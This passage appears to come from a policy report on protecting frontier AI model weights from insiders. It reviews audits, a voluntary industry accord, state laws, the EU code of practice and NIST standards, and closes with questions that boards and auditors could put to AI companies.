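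OpenAI cites two common forms of outside assurance, SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accounting firm tests whether a company's chosen controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 certification covers the company's system for managing security. Both normally examine controls such as closing leavers' accounts, so they cover some insider risks. But a company could pass both even if hundreds of its staff could open the weight files.

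Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Internal controls could include limits on staff access, but the accord isn't legally enforceable, and an auditor the company pays may examine only what the company asks it to.

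California's SB 53 addresses insiders more directly by requiring large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require an independent audit of the controls. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, so it has produced no evidence yet.

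The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers insiders. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), which is based on the code, includes "insider threat mitigations" and limits on unmonitored internal access to weights. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code, which is probably why the framework has an entry on insiders.

An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt the institute's main security catalogue to AI. NIST gave the project this name in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It plans five overlays, including one for developers, and has so far released a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. The catalogue already includes a control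 on insider-threat programmes, so the developers' overlay could well cover them. Until NIST publishes that overlay, an auditor could use RAND's 262 controls for SL3.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such systems work less well when the body in charge, the requirements, the checking or the enforcement is weak. The White House accord provides for checking but has no legal enforcement.

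The study compares four approaches to AI security: mandatory government standards, authorisation for companies that sell to the government, certification by an industry body, and voluntary cooperation. It predicts that mandatory standards would give the most security and impose the heaviest burden. Only mandatory standards would use in-person inspections, government penetration tests and whistleblowers' reports to check whether companies comply, and all three could help expose insider risks that a company would rather not mention. Under voluntary cooperation, companies could also have access to government penetration tests but could decline them. However, the study is about security in general, and its summary refers to staff mainly as whistleblowers and as people the government might help vet.

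### Questions to ask

A company may have good reasons not to publish the answers to these questions. It should still be able to give them in confidence to its board, an auditor or a government.

- How many people could copy the full weights today, including anyone who could grant themselves permission and anyone at a cloud company?
- Which insiders does the company not expect to stop?
- When did an outside team last start with a contractor's permissions, how far did it get, and who noticed?
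- Which problems from that test has the company still not fixed?
- How long did the slowest removal of a leaver take last year, counting every account?
- What happened to the last employee who reported an approach, and to the last one whom investigators wrongly suspected?
- When did someone last refuse a senior executive's request for access?
- Who outside the company has checked these answers, and who decided what they could see?
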